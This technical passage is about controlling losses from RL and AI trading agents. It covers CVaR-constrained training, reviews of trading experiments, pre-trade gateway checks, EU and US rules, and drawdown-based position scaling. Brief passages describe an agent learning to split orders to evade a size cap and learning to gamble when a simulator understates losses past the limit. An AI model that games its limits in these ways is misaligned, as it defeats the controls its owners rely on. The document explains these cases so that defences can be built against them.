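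The tail-loss budget in the previous section applies to daily losses, and neither version matches it exactly. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer. It subtracts a penalty from each period's reward, proportional to the CVaR of that period's loss. The penalties add up across periods, so the agent has no reason to change its plan later, but they don't limit the loss over a whole month.

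### Training to a budget

A developer who subtracts CVaR from the reward has to guess how heavily to weight it. Constrained training finds the weight automatically from a CVaR budget. The policy maximises profit minus λ × (CVaR − budget), where the weight λ, a Lagrange multiplier, is the profit needed to offset each extra dollar of CVaR. After each round, the program adds a small multiple of (CVaR − budget) to λ, without letting λ fall below zero.

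Suppose the budget is $200,000, the policy's CVaR is $255,000, and λ changes each round by 0.001 for every $1,000 between the two. λ rises by 0.055 per round until the policy takes less risk. If CVaR then falls to $180,000, λ drops by 0.02 per round and the policy can take more risk. The process settles where CVaR equals the budget, or where λ is zero because the policy stays within the budget without a penalty.

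The Lagrange multiplier may never settle if the CVaR estimate is noisy. A common refinement, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty on the square of the excess, but according to *CSPO* (2026), this can make the multiplier grow too fast and oscillate in deep RL. In *Augmented Lagrangian Risk-constrained Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization (Student Abstract)*, Enkhsaikhan and Jo (2025) apply the refinement to a portfolio agent. A separate network predicts the portfolio's VaR, and the penalty depends on how far that prediction exceeds the investor's limit. They count a prediction below the limit as zero, so their multiplier can rise but never fall. As a result, one noisy estimate can make the agent permanently more risk-averse.

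Constrained training meets its budget on average over the training data, not on every path. The protection this gives depends on which quantity is averaged. A 2% limit on the expected loss permits 99 episodes that lose 1% and one that loses everything. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to correct this weakness. A 5% limit on the 95% CVaR rules out that case, but in 100 episodes it still permits the five worst losses to be 1, 1, 1, 1 and 21%. The finished policy also doesn't check its losses against the budget, because λ exists only during training. If the market becomes twice as volatile, the policy may exceed its budget every day, and it has no mechanism for responding.

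Some methods aim for a limit that holds on every path. One approach gives any breach an infinitely bad reward, but the agent still has to learn from the paths it sees in training. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares this approach with its own. *On Control of Drawdown* (2026) proves that the drawdown limit holds for every return in an assumed range if the position size meets a certain condition, but a return outside that range can still breach the limit.

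### Why the agent must observe its peak

Suppose an account is worth $9 million and its holdings lose 1%. If the account's previous high was also $9 million, the loss starts a new drawdown of 1%. If the high was $10 million, the loss deepens the drawdown from 10% to 10.9%, which is much closer to a 15% limit than in the first case. An agent that observes only the market, its holdings and the account's value cannot distinguish the two cases, so it learns a compromise that suits neither. Adding the running peak or the current drawdown to its observation fixes this. *On Control of Drawdown* uses both the current value and the peak.

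Reducing drawdowns involves a trade-off even when the agent observes everything it needs. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) simulates an investor penalized for time spent below a recent high. The trained policy halved total drawdown (depth multiplied by time) compared with the best strategy that ignores drawdown, but its final wealth was worth about 10% less to the investor, excluding the penalty.

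A drawdown penalty has little effect if it is much smaller than the other terms in the reward. *PPO-HRAP* gives its agent the current drawdown and penalises only increases in it, so the agent is not penalised repeatedly for an old loss. When the VIX, an index of expected share volatility, is at its usual level, a 1% fall from the account's peak lowers the reward by 0.01 through lost return and by only 0.0005 through the drawdown penalty. The strongest setting raises that penalty to only 0.00125. By comparison, the reward falls by 0.005 when the agent's position differs by half the account from the one a fixed rule recommends. The reward therefore trains the agent mainly to follow that rule.

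At the other extreme, *MARS* (Chen, Li and Wang, 2026) subtracts twice the maximum drawdown of the last 30 days from the reward every day, so a 5% drawdown lowers the reward by 0.1 per day, ten times what a 1% gain adds. Its agents observe cash, holdings, prices and technical indicators, but not the drawdown that dominates this penalty.

### What five trading experiments found

The table compares the designs of the five experiments. A seed fixes the random choices made in training, so comparing results from several seeds shows how much they depend on luck.

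| Study | What training discourages | Seeds | Trading cost | Baselines without RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moghimi and Ku | CVaR of three-month returns | Several | 0.25% | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Nested CVaR of daily losses | 20 | 0.05%, in the test only | Holding Bitcoin; constant small positions |
| *PPO-HRAP* | Increases in drawdown | 5 on its main fund, 1 on two others | 0.1% | Holding the fund; two standard allocation rules |
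| Chen and colleagues | A predicted risk score; recent drawdown and volatility | 1 | Included, rate not stated | The market index |
| Enkhsaikhan and Jo | VaR above a limit | Not stated | 0.25% | None |

Wu and colleagues have the best design. Their agent chooses among six positions, from fully short to fully long. They tested it on the last 918 days of a Bitcoin record that ends in June 2026. Its maximum drawdown averaged 6.5%, compared with 52.2% for holding Bitcoin, and its Sharpe ratio was 0.93, compared with 0.49. The agent returned 23.6% in total, less than the 35.4% from holding Bitcoin.

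The more informative baseline is a constant position of 20% in Bitcoin. Its average loss on the worst 40% of days, the study's unusually mild definition of the tail, was 0.42%, against 0.41% for the agent. The two also had almost identical volatility. The agent's smallest possible position was 20%, long or short. It must have chosen that size nearly every day, so its training limited tail losses by keeping positions small. The constant position had a larger drawdown, 12.6%, so the agent's choice of direction did help in one period of one market. That advantage is sensitive to trading costs, because at the agent's rate of trading, raising the cost from 0.05% to 0.1% would lower its Sharpe ratio to about 0.6.

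In theory, a CVaR limit can do more than shrink positions. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) derives solutions that mainly change the worst outcomes for final wealth and leave the rest of the distribution largely unchanged. Moghimi and Ku's results give only weak evidence that trained agents achieve this. Their agents divided money between a US share fund, gold and cash, and were tested on the last fifth of the data from 2005 to 2024. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the agent that supplied the training data, the average score over the worst 20% of test episodes rose from 0.8 with ordinary training to 33.2 with pure CVaR training. However, the standard deviation across seeds was 40.6, larger than the gain, and the maximum drawdown stayed at 24%.

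A mixed objective that gave the average return a fifth of the weight worked better. Its tail score was 30.7, with a standard deviation of 15.9, and the maximum drawdown fell to 15.3%. The score for average return fell from 100 to 85, and the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Keeping about 37% of the ordinary agent's account in cash would have cut its drawdown by a similar amount without changing its Sharpe ratio, but the study did not test this. The mixed objective is still the better choice for a developer who wants CVaR training, because its results depend less on the random seed.

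In *PPO-HRAP*, the traded position is 60% the fixed rule's recommendation and 40% the agent's. On a US share fund in 2020–2022, this blend had an average maximum drawdown of 18.8%, compared with 34.1% for holding the fund. The paper does not test the rule alone, so RL may not have contributed to the improvement. An agent trained only for profit had an even smaller average drawdown, 4.7% over five seeds. However, the paper's main comparison reports a 34.1% drawdown for that agent on one of the same five seeds. That run alone would make the average at least 6.8%, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

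Chen and colleagues combine ten agents with different tolerances for risk. "Safety critics" predict each action's risk from concentration, borrowing and volatility, and training penalises an action only if its predicted risk exceeds that agent's threshold. On shares from the Dow Jones index, the system's maximum drawdown was 16.8% in 2022, against 19.7% for the index, and 5.4% in 2024, against 6.1%. It returned 29.5% in 2024, nearly twice as much as the index. But the return was only 12.0% with five agents and 19.7% with fifteen. Such large differences from a minor design choice suggest that luck played a part, especially as the results come from a single random seed. Chen and colleagues also report using 50 members of the Dow, although the index has only 30. Hard rules capped each position at 20% and banned short selling. The system was not tested without these rules or without the safety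 critics, so it is unclear which of them reduced the losses.

Enkhsaikhan and Jo report that their agent never breached its VaR limit in testing, while an agent trained only on expected return breached it 154 times. Their agent's annual return was lower, at 35.7% compared with 40.3%. This result is the clearest sign that a multiplier can keep a policy within a limit. But they don't name the assets or give the dates, and VaR does not measure how large the worst losses are.

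None of the five papers gives good evidence that training an agent to avoid large losses works better than simply holding smaller positions. An owner considering such an agent should ask for a test that compares the two approaches with the same costs and at the same volatility.

### Losses the data do not contain

A more basic objection is that an agent cannot learn to avoid a loss that never appears in its training data. The CVaR formula averages over training episodes, so a crash missing from them does not affect the estimate or trigger an update. Even a crash that occurs in one episode per thousand on average is absent from 37% of samples of 1,000 episodes.

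Real price histories provide little data on large losses. Twenty years contain 80 separate three-month periods, so the worst 5% is only four periods. Moghimi and Ku start their episodes on random dates, which creates many more episodes but no additional crises. Sampling the bad periods more often doesn't add any either.

Their test was milder than the training data, so it doesn't settle the matter. The ordinary agent's maximum drawdown was 49% in the training years and 24% in the test. *PPO-HRAP* is more relevant because its agent trained on 2010–2017 and then faced the 2020 crash. In its main comparison, an agent trained only for profit held the fund and took the full 34.1% drawdown. The hybrid did better, but people who knew about crashes had written protection into its fixed rule, which recommends an 80% short position when prices are falling and the VIX is extreme. Even if the learned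 part had stayed fully invested, the blend would have been 8% short (0.4 × 100% − 0.6 × 80%).

When the training data lacks large losses, the usual approach is to simulate them. This can work, at least inside a simulator, where Pérez Mendoza and Godin reduced their hedging policy's errors on the most extreme paths by changing how they trained it. Another option is adversarial training, in which a second program disturbs the market to make the agent fail. Mead and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how cautious the resulting policy will be.

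The developer must also choose how often simulated crashes happen. Suppose a fully invested account loses 40% in a crash and 8% in each of the other episodes in its worst 5%. If 1% of all episodes contain a crash, the 95% CVaR is 14.4%. If only 0.2% do, the CVaR is 9.3%. To meet a 7.2% budget, the agent would have to halve its positions in the first case but cut them by less than a quarter in the second. The developer cannot determine the right frequency from any price history, so the owner should approve the frequency as deliberately as the budget.

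The agent can learn more from a simulated crash if something in its observations changes beforehand. If the price drops 40% overnight without warning, the only useful lesson is to hold less all the time, and a cap on position size achieves that more reliably. If losses build over days or weeks, the agent can learn to sell or adjust a hedge while there is still time.

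## Checking every order before it reaches the market

A cap on position size protects an account only if the agent cannot exceed it. Firms usually enforce such caps in a gateway, a program that tests every order and forwards only those that pass. Only the gateway should hold the login for the broker or exchange. These tests, known as pre-trade controls, work the same way for an RL policy and a language-model agent.

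### One order, seven checks

Suppose the $10 million account has fallen to $9.1 million, a drawdown of 9%. The account holds 40,000 shares priced at $50 each, and the agent proposes to buy 40,000 more at the same price. The thresholds in this example are illustrative.

The gateway first checks that the price is fresh, because most of the later checks use it. If the latest price is more than a second old, the gateway rejects the order. Without this check, a feed that froze at $50 while the share fell to $46 would mislead both the agent and the gateway. The account's records of cash and holdings need the same test. Guidance from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), includes warnings for old data among the safeguards expected even of firms that trade without algorithms. When an agent runs unattended, nobody may be there to read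 a warning, so the gateway needs to reject the order.

A price collar then rejects any order priced too far from the market. With a 2% collar and a market price of $50, the agent cannot bid more than $51. This catches misplaced decimal points and stops a policy from chasing a price upwards in a thin market. A collar that is too tight can also trap the agent in a losing position when prices move fast.

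The order must also be within a maximum value of $2.5 million and a maximum volume of 60,000 shares. Each limit covers a gap in the other. If the data feed wrongly shows a price of $5, an order for 400,000 shares appears to be worth only $2 million, but it fails the volume limit. An order for 40,000 shares priced at $700 passes the volume limit but fails the value limit, at $28 million. (An oversized order was behind Citigroup's 2022 trading error.)

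Position and leverage caps apply to what the account would hold after the trade. This order would raise the holding to $4 million, or 44% of the account, which is within a cap of 50%. The gateway must count unfilled orders as if they had been filled. Otherwise, an agent that resends a $2 million order because the confirmation is late could get three purchases approved against the same $2 million holding and end up with $8 million. The leverage cap adds long and short positions together, because an account that is $9 million long and $9 million short can lose on both.

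Cumulative checks cover orders that an algorithm splits up. If the agent sends its 40,000 shares as 40 orders of 1,000, each piece is far below the size limits. ESMA expects firms to apply the limits to the original order as well as to the pieces, and to keep a running total. The total stops a faulty program that keeps sending pieces after the order is complete, as Knight Capital's did in 2012. This check matters most for an execution agent such as Aiden. It also prevents an RL agent from getting around the size limit by splitting orders itself. If the training environment rejects single orders above $2.5 million and larger positions earn more reward, the agent can learn to send two orders of $2 million instead.

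A message limit caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations an agent can send per second. It catches a policy that flips rapidly between two actions. When the agent reaches the limit, the gateway should hold back new orders but still forward cancellations, or the agent won't be able to withdraw its unfilled orders.

The capital threshold covers all the agents that share the same money. If the firm's threshold is $40 million and its agents already hold $37 million, a $2 million order brings the total to $39 million and passes. But if another agent requests $2 million at the same moment, the gateway could check both orders against the same remaining $3 million and approve them, bringing the total to $41 million. To prevent this, the gateway must reserve each order's amount before releasing the order.

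### When a check cannot run

If the gateway cannot complete a check, it should reject the order. Checks are most likely to fail when trading is most dangerous, for example when a surge of orders overloads the risk system or a fault cuts off prices.

When data is missing or undefined, small coding decisions determine whether the gateway blocks an order. If the position database returns nothing and the program treats this as zero, the gateway will approve orders as if the account were empty. Undefined numbers cause a similar problem, because most programming languages treat the comparison of an undefined number with a limit as false. The rule "reject if exposure is above the cap" then lets the order through, whereas "accept only if exposure is within the cap" rejects it.

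Blocking orders has dangers too. A blocked hedging agent, for example, cannot buy the shares it needs in a rising market. The gateway should always forward cancellations, and the firm needs a separate, tested way for a person to reduce risk while the agent is blocked.

### Hard and soft blocks

A hard block rejects an order outright. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns a person, who may let the order through. With a soft block at $1.5 million and a hard block at $2.5 million, the agent's $2 million order would need a person's approval.

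Under ESMA's guidance, traders must not override a hard block themselves, even with someone else's consent. The firm must first review the threshold, and it should involve its risk and compliance departments in any change. A limit that the trading desk can override does not count as a hard block. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require deliberate effort, such as re-entering the order, and that repeated warnings trigger an alert to the staff who monitor trading.

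This guidance on soft blocks assumes that a trader is present. With an autonomous agent, a soft block only works if the agent can't approve its own order, so the gateway has to hold the order until a person responds and reject it if nobody responds in time.

ESMA also expects firms to base their thresholds on data, test the controls before using them, and record how often each one triggers. If a check never triggers, it may be well set, too loose or broken. Firms can find out which by sending test orders that should fail.

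### Shrinking an order instead of rejecting it

The $2 million order passed all seven checks, but none of them took the 9% drawdown into account. A safety layer can do so. It is code that changes a proposed action to the nearest one that satisfies the limits, an operation mathematicians call projection:

minimise (u − u₀)² over all allowed actions u

Here u₀ is the agent's proposal. With a single share, projection cuts the order to the largest allowed size. With several shares, the cut has to be divided among them. For example, if the agent proposes holding $3 million of share A and $2 million of share B, but the total limit is $3 million, the nearest allowed portfolio is $2 million of A and $1 million of B. Projection takes the same dollar amount from each, which cuts A by a third and B by half. A developer who wants to keep the original proportions must instead scale both positions down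 by the same percentage. One who wants to avoid trading an illiquid share can give changes in that share more weight in the formula.

The nearest allowed action is not always the least risky one. If a hedging agent needs 10,000 shares to offset an option and a size limit cuts the order to 5,000, half the risk remains. The agent's limits should therefore apply to the combined risk of the option and the shares.

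The gateway's other checks should come after the safety layer, so that they test the order the firm will send. They also protect against faults in that layer.

### Slowing down before the limit

A layer that only forbids a drawdown above 15% lets the agent take full risk at 14.9%. Control barrier functions, which engineers developed to keep machines such as robots and cars within safe limits, make the restriction gradual. Let h be the distance to the limit. The layer allows an action only if

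h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining distance that the agent may use in one step. At a drawdown of 9% and a limit of 15%, h is 6 percentage points. If γ is 0.3, at least 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 points must remain after the next step, so the account may lose at most 1.8 points, or $180,000 on the $10 million high.

To turn this into a position limit, the owner must assume a worst price move for one step. If that is 6%, the largest allowed position is $180,000 / 0.06 = $3 million, which is 30% of the equity high and 33% of the current $9.1 million. The account already holds $2 million of shares, which leaves room for $1 million more, so the layer cuts the agent's purchase from 40,000 shares to 20,000.

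If the worst move then happens at every step, the drawdown rises from 9% to 10.8%, 12.1% and 12.9%, and keeps rising by smaller amounts without reaching 15%. This assumes the layer can place sell orders itself. At a drawdown of 12%, the largest allowed position is $1.5 million, so an agent that still holds $3 million must sell half. A gateway that only filters orders cannot force that sale if the agent proposes no trade.

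The guarantee holds only if the actual move is no worse than the assumed worst move. The table shows how larger overnight falls would affect the $3 million position.

| Fall in the share price | Loss | Drawdown afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $180,000 | 10.8% |
| 10% | $300,000 | 12% |
| 20% | $600,000 | 15% |
| 30% | $900,000 | 18% |

The account stays within its limit for any single fall of up to 20%, the assumed move divided by γ. A lower γ therefore leaves a margin for error and makes the account approach the limit more gradually. With γ at 1, the layer would allow a $10 million position, and any fall of more than 6% would breach the limit.

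Individual shares sometimes fall by more than 20% overnight, such as after bad results. If the owner assumed a worst move of 25%, the largest allowed position would shrink to $720,000. The owner cannot determine from price history which figure is right. The worst move also depends on the length of a step, and an agent that trades every minute during the day still faces a step of more than 60 hours over a weekend.

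### What has been proved and tested

*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) applies these ideas to an agent that hedges with instruments linked to the S&P 500 and the VIX. An RL policy trained to reduce CVaR proposes trades. At each step, a solver looks for the trades closest to the proposed ones that satisfy the barrier conditions, stay within limits on the size and speed of trading, keep hedging error within an acceptable band, and agree in direction with a set of signals. If no trades meet all these constraints, the solver can relax only the barrier conditions, at a heavy penalty, even though they are the ones meant to guarantee safety.

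Zhang proves that an account that starts within its limits stays there if three conditions hold. The difference between the predicted and actual next state must have a known maximum, the barrier condition must include a margin large enough to absorb that difference, and the solver must succeed without relaxing any constraint. The first condition plays the same role as the assumed 6% move. However, the optimisation problem in the paper leaves out the margin, so solving it guarantees only that the predicted state is safe. Zhang also proves that the problem will still have a solution at the next step, but the proof assumes that little changes between steps, so it doesn't cover a crash.

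Zhang tested the system only in simulated markets, some with different volatility, correlations and trading costs from the baseline simulation. Zhang reports smaller extreme losses than when the solver was used without the RL policy, but shows the improvement only in charts. Zhang also reports no breaches of the hard limits whenever the solver succeeded without relaxing them, but this follows largely from the definition of success. It would be more useful to know how often the solver failed, which Zhang calls rare without giving a rate. When Zhang replaced the CVaR objective with ordinary RL, the hard limits still held but extreme losses were worse, which suggests that the safety layer does not replace risk-averse training.

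Tail-Safe is not evidence that a drawdown barrier works. Zhang lists one as an illustration and leaves its development to future work.

A companion paper, *Tail-Safe Stochastic-Control SPX-VIX Hedging* (Zhang, 2025), does give figures, but its controller is based on optimisation and contains no trained RL policy. The average loss on the worst 2.5% of 2,400 simulated paths was 396.67, which was 3.60, or about 1%, lower than the baseline. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement was 0.54 to 6.48.

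In an earlier study using real prices, *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Barrier Functions for Adaptive Risk Management*, Li, Huang and Tam (2023) trained an RL agent to divide money among the stocks of ten large US companies and added a controller that adjusted the portfolio when its estimated volatility was too high. From January 2021 to October 2022, the maximum drawdown averaged 25.8% over ten runs, compared with 53.4% for the same RL algorithm without the controller. The S&P 500 fell about 25% from its high in that period, so the controller reduced the agent's drawdown from about twice that of the index to roughly the same level.

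Most of the improvement came from lowering the volatility limit when expected returns were poor. Without this and another adaptive feature, the controller reduced the maximum drawdown only to 48.9%. Li and colleagues also loosened the limit step by step whenever no portfolio met it. Their result is an early sign that a controller can help an RL agent, but it does not show that a fixed limit will hold.

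An owner who installs a safety layer needs to decide in advance what happens when the solver fails. Zhang proposes switching to the baseline controller, but that controller also relies on a solver and could fail for the same reason. Cancelling open orders and blocking any new exposure is simpler. It is also worth logging every intervention, as Zhang suggests, with the limit that caused it and the size of the change. If the layer changes most of an agent's orders, the agent's policy is not suited to its limits.

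### What the rules require

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct access to a market to have systems that reject orders exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The systems must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and those that appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot supply the only checks on its own agent. However, the broker chooses the thresholds to protect itself, so they may be far looser than the customer's own loss limit.

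Article 15 of RTS 6, the EU's detailed rules for algorithmic trading by investment firms, requires price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes, message limits, and a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a member of staff turns it back on. Firms must also set market and credit risk limits and block orders that threaten their own risk thresholds. According to ESMA, a firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with these rules. The rules also apply when a person approves each order, if a computer chose the order's price, size or timing.

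ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 explains how supervisors should apply RTS 6. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory, strongly recommends soft blocks, and considers it insufficient to check only the individual pieces of an order. It acknowledges that RTS 6 does not specifically address AI, but firms should still consider the risks of signals from RL, neural networks and generative AI when they design their controls. They must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. AI-based trading is currently outside the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, although that category is reviewed annually.

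None of the three specifically requires a drawdown limit. An agent could lose half its account through a long series of orders with reasonable prices and sizes without triggering any of the five controls that ESMA lists. The firm decides whether to have a drawdown limit and what it should be. If it adopts one as a risk threshold, Article 15 would appear to oblige it to block orders that threaten that limit. Code that enforces the limit by resizing orders would count as algorithmic trading under ESMA's definition, so the firm must test and control it like any other trading algorithm.

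Regulators have found that most firms have the basic controls. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it examined, which trade with their own money. It drew on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data requests and meetings. Many of the firms ran the controls at an internal gateway, so that an order in breach could not leave the firm. ESMA's wider exercise in 2024 also found controls at most firms, but they varied in quality and were not always robust.

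The FCA's review found mainly organisational weaknesses. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. The review did not examine RL agents separately, but the same weaknesses would matter more for an agent whose policy nobody can interpret, because the firm relies more heavily on the checks around it. Each check needs a named owner who can explain its threshold and has seen it reject a test order.

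## Cutting exposure as losses grow

Rejecting orders cannot shrink positions the agent already holds, so the code that enforces a drawdown limit must also be able to sell. On the $10 million account with a 15% limit, the code can sell everything when the account falls to $8.5 million, close each position once it has lost a set percentage, or shrink all positions gradually as losses mount.

### Stopping the account or stopping each position

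A full stop is the easiest of these to build and explain, but the agent keeps trading at full size until it hits the limit. Under the Brownian model, even an account with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has a nearly four in five chance, once its drawdown reaches 14%, of hitting the stop before it makes a new high.

A stop-loss on each position limits the damage from one bad trade, but it does not cap the account's total drawdown. If an account holds ten positions of $1 million, each with a stop 10% below its purchase price, one position hitting its stop costs the account about 1%. If all ten hit their stops and the agent reinvests the remaining $9 million in ten more that do the same, the drawdown is 19%. All ten positions can also fall 9% without triggering a stop.

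Position stops can also break up hedges. Suppose the agent holds $2 million of one oil company's shares and is short $2 million of another's. If both rise 10%, the stop closes the short position at a loss of $200,000 and leaves the other exposed to the oil price. (The next section gives measured results for orders that pair a stop with a profit target.)

### The Grossman–Zhou rule

Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, worked out how an investor should trade if the account must never fall more than a fixed percentage below its peak. The investor should hold risky assets in proportion to the cushion, which is the amount by which the account exceeds its floor. With W for the account's value, M for its peak and b for a constant called the multiplier, the rule for a 15% limit is

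position = b × (W − 0.85M)

While an account is below its peak, the floor does not move, so every dollar the account gains or loses changes the cushion by a dollar. Since the position is b times the cushion, a 1% price move changes the cushion by b%. The position shrinks in proportion to the cushion, so losses never take the cushion to zero, provided that prices move continuously and the agent adjusts its position continuously.

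When the account makes a new high, the floor rises by 85 cents for every dollar gained, and only 15 cents goes to the cushion. As a result, the whole account's long-run growth rate is 15% of the growth rate of the imaginary separate account. If the agent's portfolio has an average return m above cash and a volatility s, that separate account grows at

bm − b²s²/2

The growth rate is highest when b = m/s², which is the Kelly rule for an investor with no drawdown limit. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) gives the same result for an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth. The argument above compares only rules that hold a multiple of the cushion, but Grossman and Zhou prove that such a rule is optimal for a standard class of risk-averse investors. *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model* (Cherny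 and Obłój, 2011) extends the idea to more general markets by converting the problem into one without a drawdown limit.

With m and s both at 10%, the best multiplier is 10, which gives positions of $15 million when the account is at its $10 million high. A multiplier of 6⅔ lowers those positions to $10 million and leaves some room for error if the Sharpe ratio is overestimated. With this multiplier, the loss limit still reduces long-run growth above cash to 6.7% a year, from 9.5% for an agent that always stays fully invested and has no limit. If the true Sharpe ratio is below one third, the cushion tends to shrink toward zero.

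The table shows the positions at each drawdown. The last column is for an owner who wants three times leverage when the account is at its high. The table omits position stops because the exposure they leave depends on which positions have fallen.

| Drawdown | Cushion | Full stop at 15% | Scaling, multiplier 6⅔ | Scaling, multiplier 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.5 million | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million |
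| 5% | $1 million | $9.5 million | $6.7 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $500,000 | $9 million | $3.3 million | $10 million |
| 14% | $100,000 | $8.6 million | $670,000 | $2 million |

The control barrier in the previous section is equivalent to this rule. If the account can use 30% of its remaining distance to the limit, and the assumed worst move is 6%, the multiplier is 0.3 / 0.06 = 5.

Constant-proportion portfolio insurance (CPPI), common in funds that guarantee a minimum payout, also holds a multiple of the cushion, but its floor depends on the guaranteed amount, not on the account's peak. If the account grows to $12 million, a CPPI floor of $8.5 million leaves a cushion of $3.5 million and, at a multiplier of 6⅔, allows positions of $23 million. The Grossman–Zhou floor rises to $10.2 million and allows positions of only $12 million. CPPI therefore protects the original capital but lets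 the agent risk most of its profits. *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance* (2024) studies a version whose multiplier changes over time to adapt to market conditions.

### When the price jumps past the limit

All three mechanisms need someone to buy at a price near the trigger. If the market closes at $50 and opens at $40, an order to sell at $45 is filled at about $40. With three times leverage, a 10% overnight fall costs the account 30%, twice the limit, before any code can act. The danger of such a loss is called gap risk. The next table shows the drawdown after a 10% overnight fall from each starting point.

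| Drawdown before | Full stop at 15% | Scaling, multiplier 6⅔ | Scaling, multiplier 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 11.7% | 25% |
| 10% | 19% | 13.3% | 20% |
| 14% | 22.6% | 14.7% | 16% |

The scaling rule keeps losses within the limit in any single price fall smaller than 1/b, where b is the multiplier. That is 15% for a multiplier of 6⅔ and 5% for a multiplier of 20. A larger fall exceeds the limit by the most when the account is at its high, because positions are largest then, and the owner is also least likely to be worried.

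Raising the assumed volatility is a poor way to allow for gaps. *Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators* (2009) added occasional jumps, with downward ones averaging about 10%, to an asset with 20% volatility. Producing the same gap loss without jumps took a volatility of about 62%, which gave a quite different range of final outcomes. It is better to set the multiplier from an assumed worst fall, as the control barrier does, or to buy a put option, which gains value when the price drops.

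*On Control of Drawdown* shows that an agent trading at intervals can guarantee its loss limit if and only if its worst possible loss in each period, including trading costs, does not exceed the cushion. The cushion therefore caps the positions of any policy that guarantees the limit. An agent that always invests a fixed share of its account can also guarantee a 15% limit, but only by investing very little. If the worst daily fall is 10% and could happen on every one of 252 days, the fixed share must be below 0.65%, or $65,000 at the start. The cushion rule allows a position of $15 million when the account is at its high, because it can cut the position after each loss.

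The paper's simulations of a US share fund and a Treasury bond fund also gave cushion-based policies a higher expected return than a fixed split between the funds at every loss limit above zero. They could not test gap risk, because they drew their returns from the same record that defined the worst case. *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (2005) also proves that the original rule no longer gives the best long-run growth when the investor can trade only at intervals.

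### Missed recoveries and restarts

Cutting positions after a fall means holding less when prices recover. Suppose a $10 million account is at its high when its assets fall 5% overnight, and they then regain their old price. An account that stays fully invested returns to $10 million. With a multiplier of 6⅔, the agent cuts its holdings to $6.7 million after the fall, so the account recovers to only $9.85 million. With a multiplier of 20, the fall uses up the entire cushion, so the account is in cash when prices recover.

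Small fluctuations have the same effect. If prices fluctuate with 10% volatility over a year and end where they began, an account at a 5% drawdown with a multiplier of 6⅔ loses about $170,000, provided it makes no new high on the way. Trading costs add to the loss. Adjusting only when the position is far from its target reduces these costs but leaves the account over-exposed for longer when prices fall.

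Even if the cushion is never exhausted, it can take years to rebuild. At a drawdown of 14% and a Sharpe ratio of 1, an account with a multiplier of 6⅔ needs about six years on average to regain its high. An owner who would shut down the agent long before then gains little from reducing exposure gradually over the last few percentage points of drawdown, and may prefer to stop the agent at a 12% drawdown and investigate.

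The rule "resume when the drawdown has halved" does not work after a full stop, because the account is in cash and cannot recover its losses by trading. It can work after a partial cut. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates wealth-management agents that halve their exposure when a client's drawdown exceeds 15% and restore it when the drawdown recovers to 7.5%. The gap between the two thresholds prevents constant switching, but at half exposure the invested assets must rise by about 18% before the agent restores full exposure.

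Restarting after a full stop needs a different trigger, such as a completed review or the recovery of a paper account in which the agent has kept trading. The paper account gives evidence about the agent, but if the firm waits for it to climb from $8.5 million to $9.25 million, the real account misses a gain of nearly 9%.

If a second limit allows a total loss of 25% of the original capital, the second floor is $7.5 million and the cushion at restart is $1 million. A multiplier of 6⅔ would allow positions of $6.7 million at once. It is safer to start with a third of that and add more as the cushion grows. If the account falls to the second floor, the agent's mandate should end. An owner who won't risk more capital can instead wait for the account to earn interest. At 4%, $8.5 million earns $340,000 in a year, enough to support positions of $2.3 million at the same multiplier. Policies that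 carry information from one step to the next, as Aiden's does, also need to process the market data from the pause before they send an order.

### How a limit changes a learned agent

Suppose an agent trained without a limit has learned to keep 80–100% of its account in shares when markets are calm. At a drawdown of 10%, the scaling rule cuts its holding to 37%. The agent now observes a calm market and a 37% holding, a combination that never occurred in training. It may propose the same large purchase at every step or behave even less predictably.

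The remedy is to train the agent, at least in the later stages, with the same scaling code that will control it live. Some episodes should start at drawdowns of up to 14%, so that the agent learns how to trade at those losses. The training data must also record the trade the code allowed. If the code halves a purchase and the data include only the original proposal, the agent learns the wrong relationship between the size of a trade and its profit.

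The agent should observe both its drawdown and the largest position it may hold. *On Control of Drawdown* proves that, if returns are independent from one period to the next, the only account information an optimal policy needs is the account's value divided by its peak.

An agent can learn to gamble if its training simulator understates losses that go past the limit. Suppose the account is worth $8.6 million, the simulator ends the episode at $8.5 million, and the agent can either stay in cash or hold a trade overnight. The trade has a 40% chance of gaining $500,000 and a 60% chance of losing $600,000, so on average it loses $160,000. But if the simulator records every breach as a final value of exactly $8.5 million, the loss counts as only $100,000. In training, the trade then gains an average of 0.4 × $500,000 − 0.6 × $100,000 = $140,000, so the agent learns to take it. In a live account,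 the bad outcome leaves $8 million, which is 20% below the account's $10 million peak.

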